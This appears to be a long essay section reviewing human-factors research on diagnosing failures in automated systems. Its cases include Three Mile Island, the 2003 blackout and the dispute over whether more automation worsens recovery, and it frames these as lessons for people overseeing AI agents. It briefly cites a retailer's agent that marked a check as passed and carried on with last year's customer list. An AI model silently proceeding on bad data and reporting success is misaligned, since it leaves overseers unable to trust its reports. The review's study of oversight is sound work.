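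Risø had already worked on diagnosis from such balances. According to *The use of mass and energy balances for observation in process plant* (1980), the method applies to unforeseen failures, to several failures at once, and to failures during a sequence of operations. It works in these cases because mass and energy are conserved whatever has broken. The overseer of an AI agent has no equivalent law to rely on. But a balance would have shown only that the column was filling, not whether the cause was a shut valve, a blocked pipe or a bad meter. In an upset, vessels may also fill and empty for harmless reasons.

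Operators could have prevented the explosion without finding the valve. HSE's list of failures includes attempts to keep the cracker running when it should have been shut down. Marsh mentions efforts to restart one of its compressors amid the alarms. *Training Diagnostic Skills for Nuclear Power Plants* (Goodstein, 1986), a report on a Nordic research project, explains that operators are usually instructed to shut down when nobody understands the situation, but that this conflicts with their professional pride in keeping the plant producing.

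### The first explanation at Three Mile Island

A crew at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania held on to a wrong explanation for more than two hours. The presidential commission under John Kemeny reconstructed the events in its October 1979 report.

At about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the pumps that supplied water to the steam generators stopped, and the reactor shut itself down. Pressure in the cooling system rose and a relief valve opened, as it should have, but it then stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light on the control panel showed only whether the valve was receiving the electrical power that opened it. When the light went out, the operators thought the valve had closed.

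The control room had no gauge for the amount of water around the reactor core. Operators judged it from the level in the pressuriser, a tank that regulates the pressure of the cooling system. A high level there normally means the system has plenty of water. But the relief valve was at the top of the pressuriser, and as steam escaped through it, water rose in the tank even though the reactor was losing water. The crew concluded that the system had too much water, and their training had warned them against letting the pressuriser fill completely. Within about five minutes, they cut back the emergency pumps that had come on automatically to replace the lost water.

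Other readings didn't fit. Pressure was falling, although extra water should have kept it up. The drain pipe beyond the relief valve was hot, and one of the plant's procedures listed 200°F as a sign that the valve was open. But the operators thought the valve, or another one nearby, had been leaking slightly before the accident, so they were used to high temperatures in that pipe.

People often fixate on a first explanation because they judge readings one at a time and can usually find some reason to discount a single awkward one. Rasmussen's technicians worked this way because it was efficient, as it is in most repairs. At Three Mile Island, the rising water level on its own looked like too much water. It was strange only when considered together with the falling pressure.

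The crew stopped the leak after 2 hours and 22 minutes by closing a second valve in the same line. By then the core was badly damaged, and about half of it melted. One operator testified that a supervisor arriving for the next shift had suggested closing the valve. If so, the idea came from someone who had not spent two hours with the first explanation. The commission also reported another version, in which the crew closed the valve because they could think of nothing else to try.

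Besides fixation, the crew had to deal with more than 100 alarms that sounded early in the accident. Another crew had made the same mistake in September 1977, when a valve of the same kind stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio and the operators cut back the emergency water. That reactor had been running at only 9% of full power, the operators found the open valve after about 20 minutes, and no serious damage followed. Both crews made the error because they had learned the same misleading rule about the pressuriser, so their mental model was wrong from the start rather than eroded by automation.

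### Procedures that do not name the fault

Before the Three Mile Island accident, nuclear plants organised their emergency procedures by event. A crew had to diagnose the accident before it could choose a procedure, so a wrong diagnosis led to the wrong procedure. Goodstein adds that instructions for the major accidents a plant is designed to withstand do not necessarily cover lesser ones, as Three Mile Island had shown.

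American plants then moved to symptom-based procedures. After an emergency shutdown, the crew works through a fixed series of steps. Each step names something to check, the reading to expect, and what to do if the crew doesn't get it. The crew also keeps checking a few functions that protect the core, such as water supply and heat removal. If the water is low, the crew adds more, which it can do without knowing how the water is getting out.

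A rule of this kind would probably have been enough at Three Mile Island. The Kemeny commission concluded that the accident would have been a relatively insignificant incident if the emergency cooling had stayed on through its early stages. Operators could have kept the pumps on without finding the stuck valve. This is a serious objection to the claim that unfamiliar failures need diagnosis. In some systems a few quantities matter most, and a crew can protect those first and look for the cause later.

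Roth, Mumaw and Lewis (1994), in *An Empirical Investigation of Operator Performance in Cognitively Demanding Simulated Emergencies*, checked how far the new procedures had removed the need for diagnosis. Two nuclear plants ran specially designed emergencies on their training simulators as part of regular crew retraining. Up to 11 crews at each plant went through two emergencies, which gave 38 cases. Each crew had four or five members, including a supervisor and a technical advisor. The researchers filmed the crews and looked for actions that no step in the procedures called for.

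In one emergency, cooling water from the reactor leaked into the residual heat removal system, a separate low-pressure system that cools the reactor after shutdown. At the first plant, a procedure step required the crew to find and isolate the leak but gave no instructions for doing so. At the second, the leak spread into another cooling system. There was a procedure for this type of leak, but the steps crews were following did not always lead to it, and it did not cover the spread. Most crews looked for the leaks anyway, using pipework diagrams and alarm printouts. They also had to keep moving through the procedures to reach the one for cooling the reactor and lowering its pressure. Doing both was among the hardest parts of the exercise.

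The other emergency began with the loss of feedwater to the steam generators, and the researchers added a leak through a relief valve on the pressuriser, the same type of valve that had stuck at Three Mile Island. The procedures did not help crews find this leak. The crew's efforts to restore feedwater were already cooling the reactor, and cooling lowers the pressure, as a leak does. Crews could find the leak only by noticing that the cooling did not explain everything they saw, and most crews did so.

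At the second plant, the crews recovered the feedwater and returned to their earlier procedure, as the rules required. Some of its steps would have undone the recovery. Most crews noticed this and skipped those steps, but they had to judge whether the remaining symptoms came from the cooling or from a fault. Two crews that had a leaking valve at first attributed its symptoms to the cooling and decided against starting a safety system.

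At the first plant, the procedures allowed crews to start the safety system at their own discretion if conditions "degraded", but most didn't realise they had this choice. Few showed signs of weighing the advantages of starting it against the risk of delaying feedwater recovery. Most let conditions get worse until they reached a criterion with more explicit instructions.

At least one crew in each scenario, or about 10% of crews, had difficulty finding the source of the problem and dealing with it. Roth and colleagues conclude that the new procedures had greatly reduced, but not eliminated, the need for operators to diagnose problems and work out responses on the spot. That seems right within the limits of the study. The researchers chose emergencies that would strain the procedures, so we can't tell from the results how often real emergencies do. They also didn't test a comparison group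 using the older procedures. With about ten crews, 10% is a single crew, so the true failure rate could be much higher or lower.

Following the steps can also leave less time for diagnosis. In an earlier, smaller study that Roth and colleagues describe, crews of training instructors did most of their independent reasoning when they had little procedural work to do. A computer program that analyzed the same leaks without having to follow the procedures detected disturbances sooner and traced their implications more thoroughly than the crews did.

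Symptom-based procedures therefore weaken the argument's first premise but do not refute it. They work because engineers decided in advance which functions to protect and wrote down how. The crews still had to make a diagnosis when two faults overlapped, when their own actions could explain a symptom, and when the instructions did not fit the state of the plant.

### Displays that show the whole process

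Marsh's main lesson about displays from Milford Haven is that control-room graphics should give an overview of the process, including its mass and heat balances. An overview puts related readings side by side, so the operator doesn't have to remember one screen while looking at another. It should help most with problems that operators can detect only by comparing readings, like the level and pressure at Three Mile Island.

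In a test at Nova Chemicals, a Canadian company, operators who used redesigned displays handled simulated upsets at an ethylene plant much better than those who used conventional displays (Errington, Reising and colleagues, 2005, *Establishing Human Performance Improvements and Economic Benefit for a Human-Centered Operator Interface*). Operators with the new displays noticed the problem before the first alarm in 48% of cases, compared with 10% for those with the old ones. They dealt with it successfully in 96% of cases, compared with 70%, and took 10.6 minutes on average, compared with 18.1.

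These gains are larger than those from removing alarms in the Center for Operator Performance's stuck-valve experiment. The overview screens may not account for all of the improvement, because the redesign changed several display features at once and the group that had developed its design principles took part in the test. Success also covered the whole job, from noticing the problem to fixing it, so the figures don't show how much faster operators diagnosed it.

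### Training people to search

In *Diagnosis of plant failures from a control panel*, Shepherd, Marshall and colleagues (1977) compared three groups of trainees. One learned how the plant worked, another learned rules for searching the control panel, and the third learned neither. All three practised on a set of faults. The group with the search rules then did best at diagnosing faults they hadn't seen before. Learning the theory helped little, though plants have often taught it to operators in the hope that they would then be able to diagnose faults.

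Goodstein draws a similar lesson from studies of electronics repair, chemical plants and aviation. Highly skilled troubleshooters in those fields use search strategies that can be very effective, even on new faults, without relying on formal theory of how the system works. An overseer of an automated system may therefore need a good search strategy more than an engineer's understanding of the system. But the rules in these experiments came from people who knew the plant well, so someone still needs that knowledge to write them.

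Marshall, Duncan and Baker (1981) studied a form of training that hides the control panel. The trainee learns that something is wrong and then has to ask for each reading. This makes it hard to recognise a fault from the general look of the instruments, so the trainee has to decide what to check next and why. People who would otherwise rely on matching therefore practise tracing and testing. In a real control room, by contrast, the operator has every reading at once and has to ignore most of them.

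The Nordic project tried a course in diagnostic rules with working nuclear operators. The operators were very satisfied to have a structured method for disturbances that few or no instructions covered, and their instructors wanted diagnosis to become part of basic training. These opinions are weaker evidence than a test on new faults, because operators can be poor judges of their own performance, as the alarm-display trial at Sasol showed.

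The project also found that operators needed help forming a "view of the whole" before they could choose the right procedure, and that crew members had trouble communicating in complex and critical situations. Goodstein recommends that crews practise explaining their reasoning aloud. When an operator explains why the pressuriser is full, a colleague can ask why the pressure is falling.

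## Situation awareness and how a control room loses it

The operators at Milford Haven would have known that a column fills up when liquid keeps entering and the outlet valve is shut, but they did not know that this valve was shut. An operator's understanding of what a shut valve does is part of a mental model, which can last for years. Situation awareness includes knowing whether the valve is shut right now, and that knowledge can go out of date in a second.

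Mica Endsley, a human-factors engineer, published the standard definition of situation awareness in 1995. Its three levels are perception, comprehension and projection. Suppose a power line into a city disconnects. For a grid operator, perception means seeing that the line is carrying no power, comprehension means realising that the city's other lines have taken over its load, and projection means foreseeing that losing one more line would overload the rest.

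Comprehension and projection both draw on a mental model. *Naturalistic Decision Making in Power Grid Operations* (Greitzer and Podmore, 2008) lists the models that operators use when they restore power after a blackout. One is that voltage rises along a long line connected at only one end. An operator who knows this and sees that the far end is open can predict a dangerously high voltage there before switching the line on. An operator who never learned the rule, or who knows it but thinks the far end is connected, will not expect the problem.

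The crew at Three Mile Island misunderstood the plant's condition because they relied on a misleading rule, which was a failure of comprehension. The failure at Milford Haven was one of perception, because the operators were working from a false reading. Training can correct a misleading rule, but operators can't learn the plant's current state from training.

### Stopping the simulator to ask questions

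The best-known test is Endsley's Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT). Experimenters freeze a simulation at unpredictable moments, hide the displays, and ask participants what is happening, what it means and what will happen next. They score the answers against those of experts who know the full situation.

The Situation Awareness Control Room Inventory (SACRI) adapts this method to process control. Its questions are mostly about trends, such as whether a tank's level is higher or lower than a few minutes ago, how it compares with normal, and how it is likely to change.

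SAGAT usually detects the differences researchers expect, such as those between two displays. *Measuring Situation Awareness*, a 2026 review of 14 earlier reviews, gives a success rate of 85.5% across 152 studies, and 94% across the 64 that used the method as intended. Endsley compiled these figures herself, and they are valid only if the expected differences were real. The rate for SACRI is 75%, from only four studies.

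Reviews disagree about whether freezing a simulation, as SAGAT does, disturbs the people in it. None of the 11 studies that checked found that SAGAT harmed performance, while a rival method that asks questions as the task continues did some harm in six of 15 studies. A question can still alert a crew to something they might have missed. For example, a crew that has just answered a question about the relief valve may go and check it.

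SACRI can also miss a wrong explanation. The Three Mile Island crew could have scored well by correctly answering that the pressuriser level was high and the pressure was falling, even though they misunderstood the accident. A SAGAT question about whether the reactor was losing water would have exposed the mistake, but only if the experimenters had thought to include it.

Most studies find no significant correlation between people's ratings of their own awareness and their SAGAT scores. Self-ratings are much easier to collect, but they seem to reflect confidence and workload, and people who have just done well at a task tend to rate their awareness higher.

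### The blackout of 14 August 2003

Investigators can't pause a real emergency, so they have to reconstruct what operators knew from logs and recorded phone calls. They had plenty of both after the 2003 blackout, which cut off power to about 50 million people in the northeastern United States and Ontario. According to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004), it began on the lines of FirstEnergy, a utility that supplied Cleveland and Akron in Ohio. The day was hot but not exceptional, and until 3:05 pm the grid could have withstood any single one of more than 800 possible failures.

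| Time (pm) | On the grid and its computers | In FirstEnergy's control room |
|---|---|---|
| 2:14 | The alarm software stops working | Operators receive no more alarms and don't realise it |
| 2:27 | The Star-South Canton line touches a tree, disconnects and reconnects | AEP, a neighbouring utility, calls about it at 2:32, but operators see no sign of it |
| 2:54 | The backup server for the alarms fails | IT staff know, but do not tell the operators |
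| 3:05 | The Harding-Chamberlin line hits a tree and disconnects | Nobody notices |
| 3:32 | The Hanna-Juniper line hits a tree and disconnects | Power plants call about disturbances, and operators suspect another company's system |
| 3:41 | Star-South Canton disconnects for good | At 3:42 an operator tells IT staff that nothing seems to be updating |
| 3:45 | Smaller lines are overloading and disconnecting | The shift supervisor tells his manager they seem to be losing the system |
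| 3:56 | The Sammis-Star line is badly overloaded | Operators think AEP "must have lost some major stuff" |
| 4:06 | Sammis-Star disconnects and the blackout spreads beyond Ohio | |

The alarm program had stalled while processing one alarm, and new data piled up behind it. When its server failed at 2:41, the backup server took over the stalled program along with everything else, and failed 13 minutes later. Both failures sent automatic pages to the IT staff, who restarted the main server. Their diagnostics showed every process running, but the alarms were still frozen. Like the column check in the retailer's pipeline, the diagnostics passed because they did not test for what had gone wrong. The IT staff could have discovered the problem by asking an operator whether any alarms were arriving.

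The operators took the lack of alarms to mean that nothing had changed. The rest of the control system was still collecting correct data, so they could have found the missing lines by checking their displays one at a time, but they had no reason to do so while they believed the alarms worked. There were small signs of trouble. Screens that normally refreshed within three seconds sometimes took as long as 59, and the pens on the strip charts drew flat lines. Investigators found no indication that anyone noticed the charts.

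Engineers can set up an alarm system to signal its own failure, but FirstEnergy's had no such function. An employee who checks an agent pipeline only when a monitor sends an alert likewise treats a lack of alerts as a sign that the pipeline is working. Ontario's operators had the opposite problem once the blackout reached them. *An insider's perspective on the worst blackout in North America* (Jones, 2023) reports that their supervisor saw four alarms and then 30,000 more.

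Phone calls could have corrected the operators' understanding of the grid. When AEP called again at 3:19 to confirm that Star-South Canton had disconnected earlier, a FirstEnergy operator replied that he had received no alarms and so saw no problem. He didn't know that the alarm system had failed. But the callers were sometimes wrong or unsure. A minute after its 3:19 call, AEP decided to treat its own evidence as a "fluke". At 3:45 a tree-trimming crew reported a fault but named the wrong line, and the operator could see that power was still flowing on the line they named.

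The Midwest ISO, which coordinated reliability across the region, should have been able to warn FirstEnergy. Its computer model estimated the state of the grid every five minutes, and a second program used the estimates to test what would happen if another line failed. Around midday an analyst turned off the model's automatic runs to fix an error, then forgot to turn them back on and went to lunch. When staff restarted the model, it failed again because it had the wrong status for a line elsewhere in Ohio. It was not fully working until 4:04, two minutes before the Sammis-Star line disconnected.

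Inside FirstEnergy, the operators rarely told one another about the calls they received. One worked across the hall from the others, each kept a separate handwritten log, and the room had no wall map of the grid that might have shown which lines were out of service. The task force considered this lack of sharing the most critical reason it took so long to put the clues together.

### What better awareness could have changed

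The investigators sorted the causes into four groups. FirstEnergy and its regional reliability council did not understand the weaknesses of FirstEnergy's system. FirstEnergy's operators had inadequate situational awareness. The company had let trees grow too close to its lines. And the organisations that oversaw the wider grid did not give effective help with diagnosis. The investigators treated poor understanding of the system and poor awareness of its current state as separate causes.

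AEP's response shows why both matter. By 3:35 it could see that the Star-South Canton line was overloaded, and it asked PJM, another regional coordinator, to arrange a 350-megawatt reduction in power transfers. Neither knew that Hanna-Juniper had already disconnected. They also didn't recognise that the reduction would barely help, because most of the power on Star-South Canton was going to local customers. To relieve the line, FirstEnergy needed to cut off many customers around Cleveland.

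Operators had to be aware of the problem to prevent the blackout, but awareness might not have been enough. According to the task force, cutting off 1,500 megawatts of demand in the Cleveland-Akron area before 4:06, about 22% of the area's demand that day, could have prevented it. Operators who had known about the first lost line at 3:05 would have had an hour to do this. They would still have had to decide to black out a fifth of the area, with no simulator training and no experience of a major disturbance. FirstEnergy could disconnect customers by remote control in only a few places. The shift supervisor recognised the danger about 20 minutes before the end, but the company never declared an emergency.

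### How grid operators build their picture

For *Human Factors for Situation Assessment in Power Grid Operations*, Guttromson, Greitzer and colleagues (2007) at the US Department of Energy's Pacific Northwest National Laboratory reviewed 619 pages of transcripts of the phone calls, covering more than 50 organisations. They analysed nine conversations of common kinds in detail and studied interviews with eight experts about the blackout.

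Operators often phoned their neighbours for information that their own displays showed or could have shown. Guttromson and colleagues think they wanted confirmation, because people and machines make mistakes and a display may mix measured values with calculated ones. Calls between neighbours are thus an ordinary way to catch a bad reading, but they failed at FirstEnergy because the operators there trusted their screens over the callers.

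Operators also asked what other people were doing or about to do, information that few tools provide. Nearly a third of the exchanges were greetings or attempts to find out who was on the line, which is a lot of time to lose in an emergency.

Operators' sense of what is normal also shifts. Guttromson and colleagues found that operators treated readings outside the usual limits as normal if these came up often enough. FirstEnergy's staff had spent part of that afternoon asking power plants to help hold up the voltage, and described conditions as not unusual for a day of high demand. This shift makes failures harder to detect, since the start of a rare one may look like an ordinary bad day. The nine conversations were a hand-picked sample, though, so they can't show how common any of these habits are.

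Greitzer and Podmore tried using conversation to measure awareness. They used transcripts of operators talking to each other while restoring a simulated grid to judge which of Endsley's levels each operator had reached at each point. This avoids freezing the simulation, but it can underrate someone who understands the situation and says nothing, and Rasmussen found that plant operators seldom explained their thinking aloud.

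### Does "lost situation awareness" explain anything?

Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel argued in 2004 that phrases like "loss of situation awareness" rename an error instead of explaining it. An investigator might say that FirstEnergy's operators missed three failed lines because they had lost situation awareness, then cite the missed lines as evidence that they had lost it. The explanation is circular, and no evidence could count against it.

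Guttromson and colleagues describe a related objection from Dekker and Lützhöft, who think that investigators judge with hindsight. Investigators already know which facts mattered, so they list the ones the operators failed to notice, though the operators did not have that knowledge. Dekker and Lützhöft want investigators to ask why the operators' view made sense to them at the time. At 3:20 pm, the view of FirstEnergy's operators was wrong but understandable. Their alarm screen was quiet, and they had a report that a line had disconnected for a moment and come back. The company that reported it was about to dismiss its own evidence.

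The question an investigator asks about a failure affects the remedy they recommend. Guttromson and colleagues give the example of the Midwest ISO's disabled model. An investigator who asks what people failed to notice will recommend fixing the model and retraining the staff, while one who asks how the failure could go unnoticed for hours will recommend that staff check instruments against each other and share their status in more than one way.

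The critics are largely right about accident reports. A utility learns little about what to change from a finding of "inadequate situational awareness." The task force's specific findings are more useful, and would be just as informative without that general heading. It found that nobody had a procedure for checking that the alarms worked, that IT staff did not talk to operators, and that there was no backup display.

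The objection works less well against experiments. Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens replied in 2008 that researchers can measure awareness separately from performance, by comparing what a person believes with the true state of the system. A participant who says during a freeze that a valve is open when it is shut has given a wrong answer, whatever happens afterwards. People can also understand the situation and choose a bad response, or misread it and get lucky. Researchers can therefore test the claim that awareness helps performance, and could find that it is false.

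### How closely awareness tracks performance

The usual yardstick is the correlation coefficient, which is 0 when two measures are unrelated and 1 when they rise together in a perfectly straight line. Endsley's review of published studies reported average correlations between 0.41 and 0.53 for different measures of awareness. Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical Significance Filtering Overestimates Effects and Impedes Falsification*, found that she had averaged only results that were statistically significant or nearly so. They went back to 38 of the papers, which reported 241 results, more than half of them not significant. The average correlation was 0.29 with all the results included, compared with 0.46 for the selected ones.

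Endsley had also given a paper full marks for predicting performance if at least one of its results was significant. With 24 participants, the median in these papers, and a true correlation of 0.29, a single result has about a 41% chance of being significant. If a paper reports three independent results, the chance that at least one is significant is

1 − (1 − 0.41)³ ≈ 0.79.

Most papers would therefore get full marks even though the relationship is fairly weak.

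A broader meta-analysis by Bakdash and five co-authors (2021) covered 678 results from 77 papers and found an average correlation of 0.26 between measured awareness and performance. Squaring that gives about 0.07, so measured awareness accounts for roughly 7% of the variation in performance. Individual results varied widely, with a plausible range from −0.15 to 0.60.

The most recent synthesis, *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (Yuan, Zhao and Jia, 2026), is worded a little more favourably. It combined 87 studies from 2000 to 2024 and describes the association between awareness and task performance as moderately positive. Of the seven factors it examined that might affect awareness, the type of task had the strongest association with it. That fits the wide spread in the earlier results and suggests that an average over many tasks is a poor guide to any particular control room.

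These averages probably understate how much awareness matters in a case like FirstEnergy's. Correlations are weaker when tests are imperfect or when most participants know enough to do the task. By contrast, operators who don't know that three lines are out won't look for a remedy. The argument about automation depends only on the claim that someone with no current picture of a system will struggle to diagnose it, and the blackout supports that.

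The averages are evidence against treating awareness as a substitute for performance. Bakdash and his co-authors warn that changes that improve awareness may not meaningfully improve performance. If people score higher on SAGAT with a new display or a lower degree of automation, an experimenter still has to make the system fail and see whether they handle the failure better.

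## Whether more automation makes its failures harder to handle

Experimenters have often given people different amounts of automation and then made it fail. People who were watching the automation often respond worse to the failure than people who were doing the task themselves, which researchers call the out-of-the-loop effect. SA Technologies, Endsley's company, describes it as trouble both detecting a failure and working out what state the system is in, so it affects diagnosis too. The effect can appear within an hour, even in someone whose skills are intact.

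It is harder to tell whether the effect grows with the degree of automation, meaning how much of a task's sensing, analysis, decision and action the machine handles. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens proposed those four stages in 2000. The retailer's software could collect the customer records and leave the rest to the marketing manager, or it could also work out who has stopped buying, choose who gets a discount and send the emails. It can also do more or less within each stage. When choosing who gets a discount, for example, it might suggest several lists of customers, suggest one, or use its own list unless the manager objects.

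A system is more automated if it does more within a stage or takes on later stages as well. This definition ranks some systems but provides no common scale, so it doesn't settle whether software that analyses everything and decides nothing is more or less automated than software that analyses little and decides a little.

### The navigation experiment of 1995

*The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (Endsley and Kiris, 1995) is the best-known early comparison. Participants made decisions in a car-navigation task, either alone or with an expert system, a program that applies stored rules to reach a recommendation. Depending on the condition, the system only advised, acted with the participant's consent, acted unless the participant objected, or decided everything itself. The system then failed, and the participants had to make the decisions themselves.

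In Endsley and Kiris's experiment, people who had worked under full automation took longer to decide after it failed than people who had worked by hand throughout. Slower decisions went with lower situation awareness, and the loss of awareness was smaller where people had kept more control. Participants under automation could still report the basic facts but understood less of what they meant. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was a shift from active to passive processing. For example, someone watching a program choose a route can notice a closed road without working out what it implies, which they would have to do if they were choosing the route themselves. Bainbridge had earlier made much the same point about operators who build up their knowledge of a plant by controlling it.

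In a later experiment, Endsley and Kaber (1999), *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, found that people had higher awareness when the computer made the decisions, but recovered worse from failures when automation had removed them from carrying out the task. Because awareness and recovery didn't move together, a drop in awareness can't fully explain the worse recovery.

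### Eighteen experiments combined

In 2014 Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and two colleagues combined 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. They expected to find what Wickens calls the lumberjack effect, after the saying that the higher the tree, the harder it falls. Under this effect, more automation improves performance and reduces workload while it works, but leaves people worse off when it breaks down.

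Few of the experiments reported the size of their effects, so the researchers used ranks. Within each experiment, they ranked the conditions by degree of automation and again by result, giving tied ranks to conditions that did not differ significantly. They calculated Kendall's tau, which measures how well the two rankings agree. It is +1 if more automation always went with a higher score, −1 if it always went with a lower one, and 0 if there was no overall trend. The averages for the four main outcomes were as follows.

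| Outcome | Experiments | Average tau |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload reported by participants | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

All four results are in the direction the lumberjack effect predicts. The firmest is the benefit while the automation worked. The fall in performance after a breakdown was also statistically significant, but it came from five of the nine experiments. The other four found little or no decline, or a slight improvement. The result for awareness was barely significant, and the result for workload fell just short of significance.

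Tau also measures how consistent a trend is, not how large. An experiment in which automation delayed people by two seconds could get the same score as one in which it delayed them by two minutes. For the awareness figure, the researchers counted some errors, such as following bad advice from the automation, as signs of lost awareness. Using lost awareness to explain errors is then partly circular, which was Dekker and Hollnagel's complaint about accident reports.

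Onnasch and her colleagues concluded that people become much more vulnerable to automation failures once the machine starts choosing what to do. In six experiments comparing automation that only gathers and analyses information with automation that also selects an action, tau for performance after a breakdown was −0.90. The researchers advised keeping operators involved in decisions wherever they may have to take over. They found no degree of automation that brought the benefits without any drawbacks.

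That −0.90 is weaker evidence than it appears, because only two of the six experiments measured how people coped after a breakdown. Both came from the Berlin group that included Onnasch and Dietrich Manzey, a co-author of the meta-analysis. The boundary is plausible because choosing an action forces a person to think about the system's state, but two experiments from one laboratory can't establish it.

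Almost all the participants were also beginners. Students took part in 14 of the 18 experiments, and a fifteenth used Air Force staff who were new to the task. The researchers found no difference between experts and novices, but with only three expert studies, they were unlikely to detect one.

### Licensed operators and a stuck valve

Greg Jamieson, an engineer at the University of Toronto, and Gyrd Skraaning, of Norway's Institute for Energy Technology, doubted that results from students would apply in control rooms. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* (2018), they asked why design guidance still relied on a model of questionable predictive value. Unlike most critics, they had access to a series of experiments with professional operators in the simulators of the Halden Reactor Project, a Norwegian nuclear research programme.

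The main evidence comes from Jamieson and Skraaning's *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020), which reanalysed a 2002 experiment. Eight crews, each of three licensed operators, worked in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces a whole nuclear plant. They used a computerised procedure system to test the valves that relieve pressure in the reactor. Every crew used a manual version of the system and three increasingly automated ones.

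The test involved opening and closing 16 pilot valves over about half an hour. One of them failed and left a relief valve stuck open, so the software could not go on to the next step. Closing a block valve in the same line would solve the problem, which is how the crew at Three Mile Island eventually stopped their leak. A disturbance followed, such as a leak in the turbine hall, and then an automatic reactor shutdown. Both put the relief system back into use, and each time the crew had to close the block valve quickly to avoid losing coolant.

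With more automation, crews responded no more slowly and handled the failure no worse. Their workload didn't change, and their measured awareness rose. Bainbridge was writing about crews and plants like these, so the result is stronger evidence than another student experiment would be. It appears to contradict the meta-analysis on three of the four outcomes.

### What has to fail

Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied with five objections in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (2020). The most important is that the experiment tested the failure of a valve in the plant, not a failure of the procedure system. The lumberjack effect is about losing the automation or being misled by it, for example when the procedure system recommends a wrong step. If a tool for managing faults keeps working, a more automated version might well help.

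In *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure*, Skraaning and Jamieson (2024) argue that researchers have defined failure either too narrowly, as a function that suddenly stops for no apparent reason, or so broadly that any surprise qualifies. Their classification keeps simple breakdowns and adds systemic failures, in which the automation works as built but receives bad inputs or meets a situation its designers did not foresee. For example, on Turkish Airlines Flight 1951, which crashed near Amsterdam in 2009, a faulty altimeter reading led a working autothrottle to reduce power as if the aircraft were landing. Another category covers breakdowns between person and machine, such as a hidden mode that changes how the system behaves.

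This classification fits real accidents better than the failures usually staged in laboratories do. Two researchers who commented on the paper had sorted 93 failure events from driving-automation experiments and found only two studies that used systemic failures. Mumaw (2024) argued in *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures* that the classification matters less than the display. He thought human-factors specialists should work on how displays show what the automation is doing, including when it performs as designed and an accident still follows.

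Endsley rejected most of the case against the lumberjack effect in her commentary, but she agreed with Skraaning and Jamieson on this point and accepted the stuck valve as representative of many automation failures. She objected that nobody had shown that people respond differently to different categories of failure. Skraaning and Jamieson conceded in their rejoinder that this evidence was still missing and said they were running simulator experiments on systemic failures.

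The stuck valve was a fair test, but of a failure that was fairly easy to notice. The software stopped when it reached a step it could not complete, which is close to the obvious kind of failure Bainbridge wanted from automation. The experiment doesn't show how crews would cope with software that marked the valve as closed and carried on, as the retailer's agent did with last year's customer list.

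### The other four objections

Critics also objected to how the experimenters measured awareness. After each scenario, the operators rated how important eight plant readings, such as pressures and temperatures, had been to what happened. They scored well if they agreed with a panel of experts about which ones mattered. Wickens and colleagues pointed out that an operator can know that a valve's position is important without knowing whether the valve is open. Endsley added that the operators answered after the scenario, when they might have worked out what they had missed during it.

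Skraaning and Jamieson defended the questionnaire as a compromise, because freezing a realistic simulation can disrupt the work, and an earlier method that tracked operators' eyes took too much labour to score, though it had agreed moderately well with an established awareness test. They also noted, correctly, that the meta-analysis had accepted indirect measures too. But the eye-tracking method's agreement with the test doesn't validate a questionnaire that replaced eye tracking. The critics are right, and the finding that automation raised awareness deserves little weight. Endsley also thinks that even a real rise in awareness would be only weak evidence against the lumberjack effect, because automation can free people to take in more information as long as nothing else competes for their attention.

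The finding of no harm to performance must be judged on its own evidence, and the critics doubted that eight crews were enough to detect any harm. Roughly, a comparison of two conditions across eight crews has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the average difference is at least about 1.2 times the standard deviation of the crews' individual differences. That is a large effect, so the study could easily have missed a moderate delay.

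Jamieson and Skraaning responded by adding data from two more scenarios in the same series of experiments. They put the power of the enlarged analysis at 94% and still found no sign of an effect on response time (p = 0.78) or task performance (p = 0.70). This is their best reply, and Endsley's critique did not address it. It makes a large effect unlikely, but power is calculated for an assumed effect size, so a smaller effect could still exist. Shayne Loft, a psychologist at the University of Western Australia who also commented on the dispute, recommended Bayesian statistics, which, unlike a high p-value, can measure how strongly data favour "no effect" over an effect.

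Whether the failures surprised the crews may matter more than the sample size. Every crew met a stuck valve in all four scenarios, and Endsley thought it highly unlikely that they were still surprised after the first. Skraaning and Jamieson replied that they had randomised the order of the conditions and that the crews had not simply learned the answer. Some never found the block valve, and others took a long time to use it again. This shows that the task stayed difficult, but not that the failures were still surprising. The first part of each scenario was also designed to give the crew a chance to see the valve fail before it mattered, so the experiment tested how crews manage a fault they could already have noticed. Loft made a related complaint that most studies in the field, including Jamieson and Skraaning's, present several failures in one session, although people often miss an automated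 system's first failure and get better at catching later ones.

Wickens and colleagues also objected that nobody had measured how well the crews performed when everything worked, so the experiment could not test the trade-off between routine performance and performance during failures. This is true, but it matters less to someone worried about overseers, whose main concern is how they handle failures.

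The last objection was that the operators themselves had noticed a problem. *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, a 2018 set of slides by Jamieson and Skraaning, reports that as the degree of automation rose, operators rated their cooperation with it worse and said they had more out-of-the-loop difficulty in carrying out the procedures. Both trends were statistically significant. Wickens and colleagues thought Jamieson and Skraaning had played this down because it did not suit their argument. Loft also wanted it taken seriously, since experienced operators may sense that they would struggle with more demanding work, even when they are coping for now.

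Skraaning and Jamieson suggest that the operators may simply have disliked unfamiliar software. The ratings were also more likely to reveal a real difference, since the published test results imply that they came from about 22 individual operators, while performance was measured for eight crews. However, the operators in the Sasol alarm trial misjudged their own performance. The ratings are a reason to repeat the experiment with a harder failure, but they can't show that performance suffered when the measurements found no decline.

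Neither side changed its position much. In *The Harder They Fall* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning did not soften their sceptical conclusion. Wickens and colleagues had called the question open for complex workplaces and asked for more studies of the same kind.

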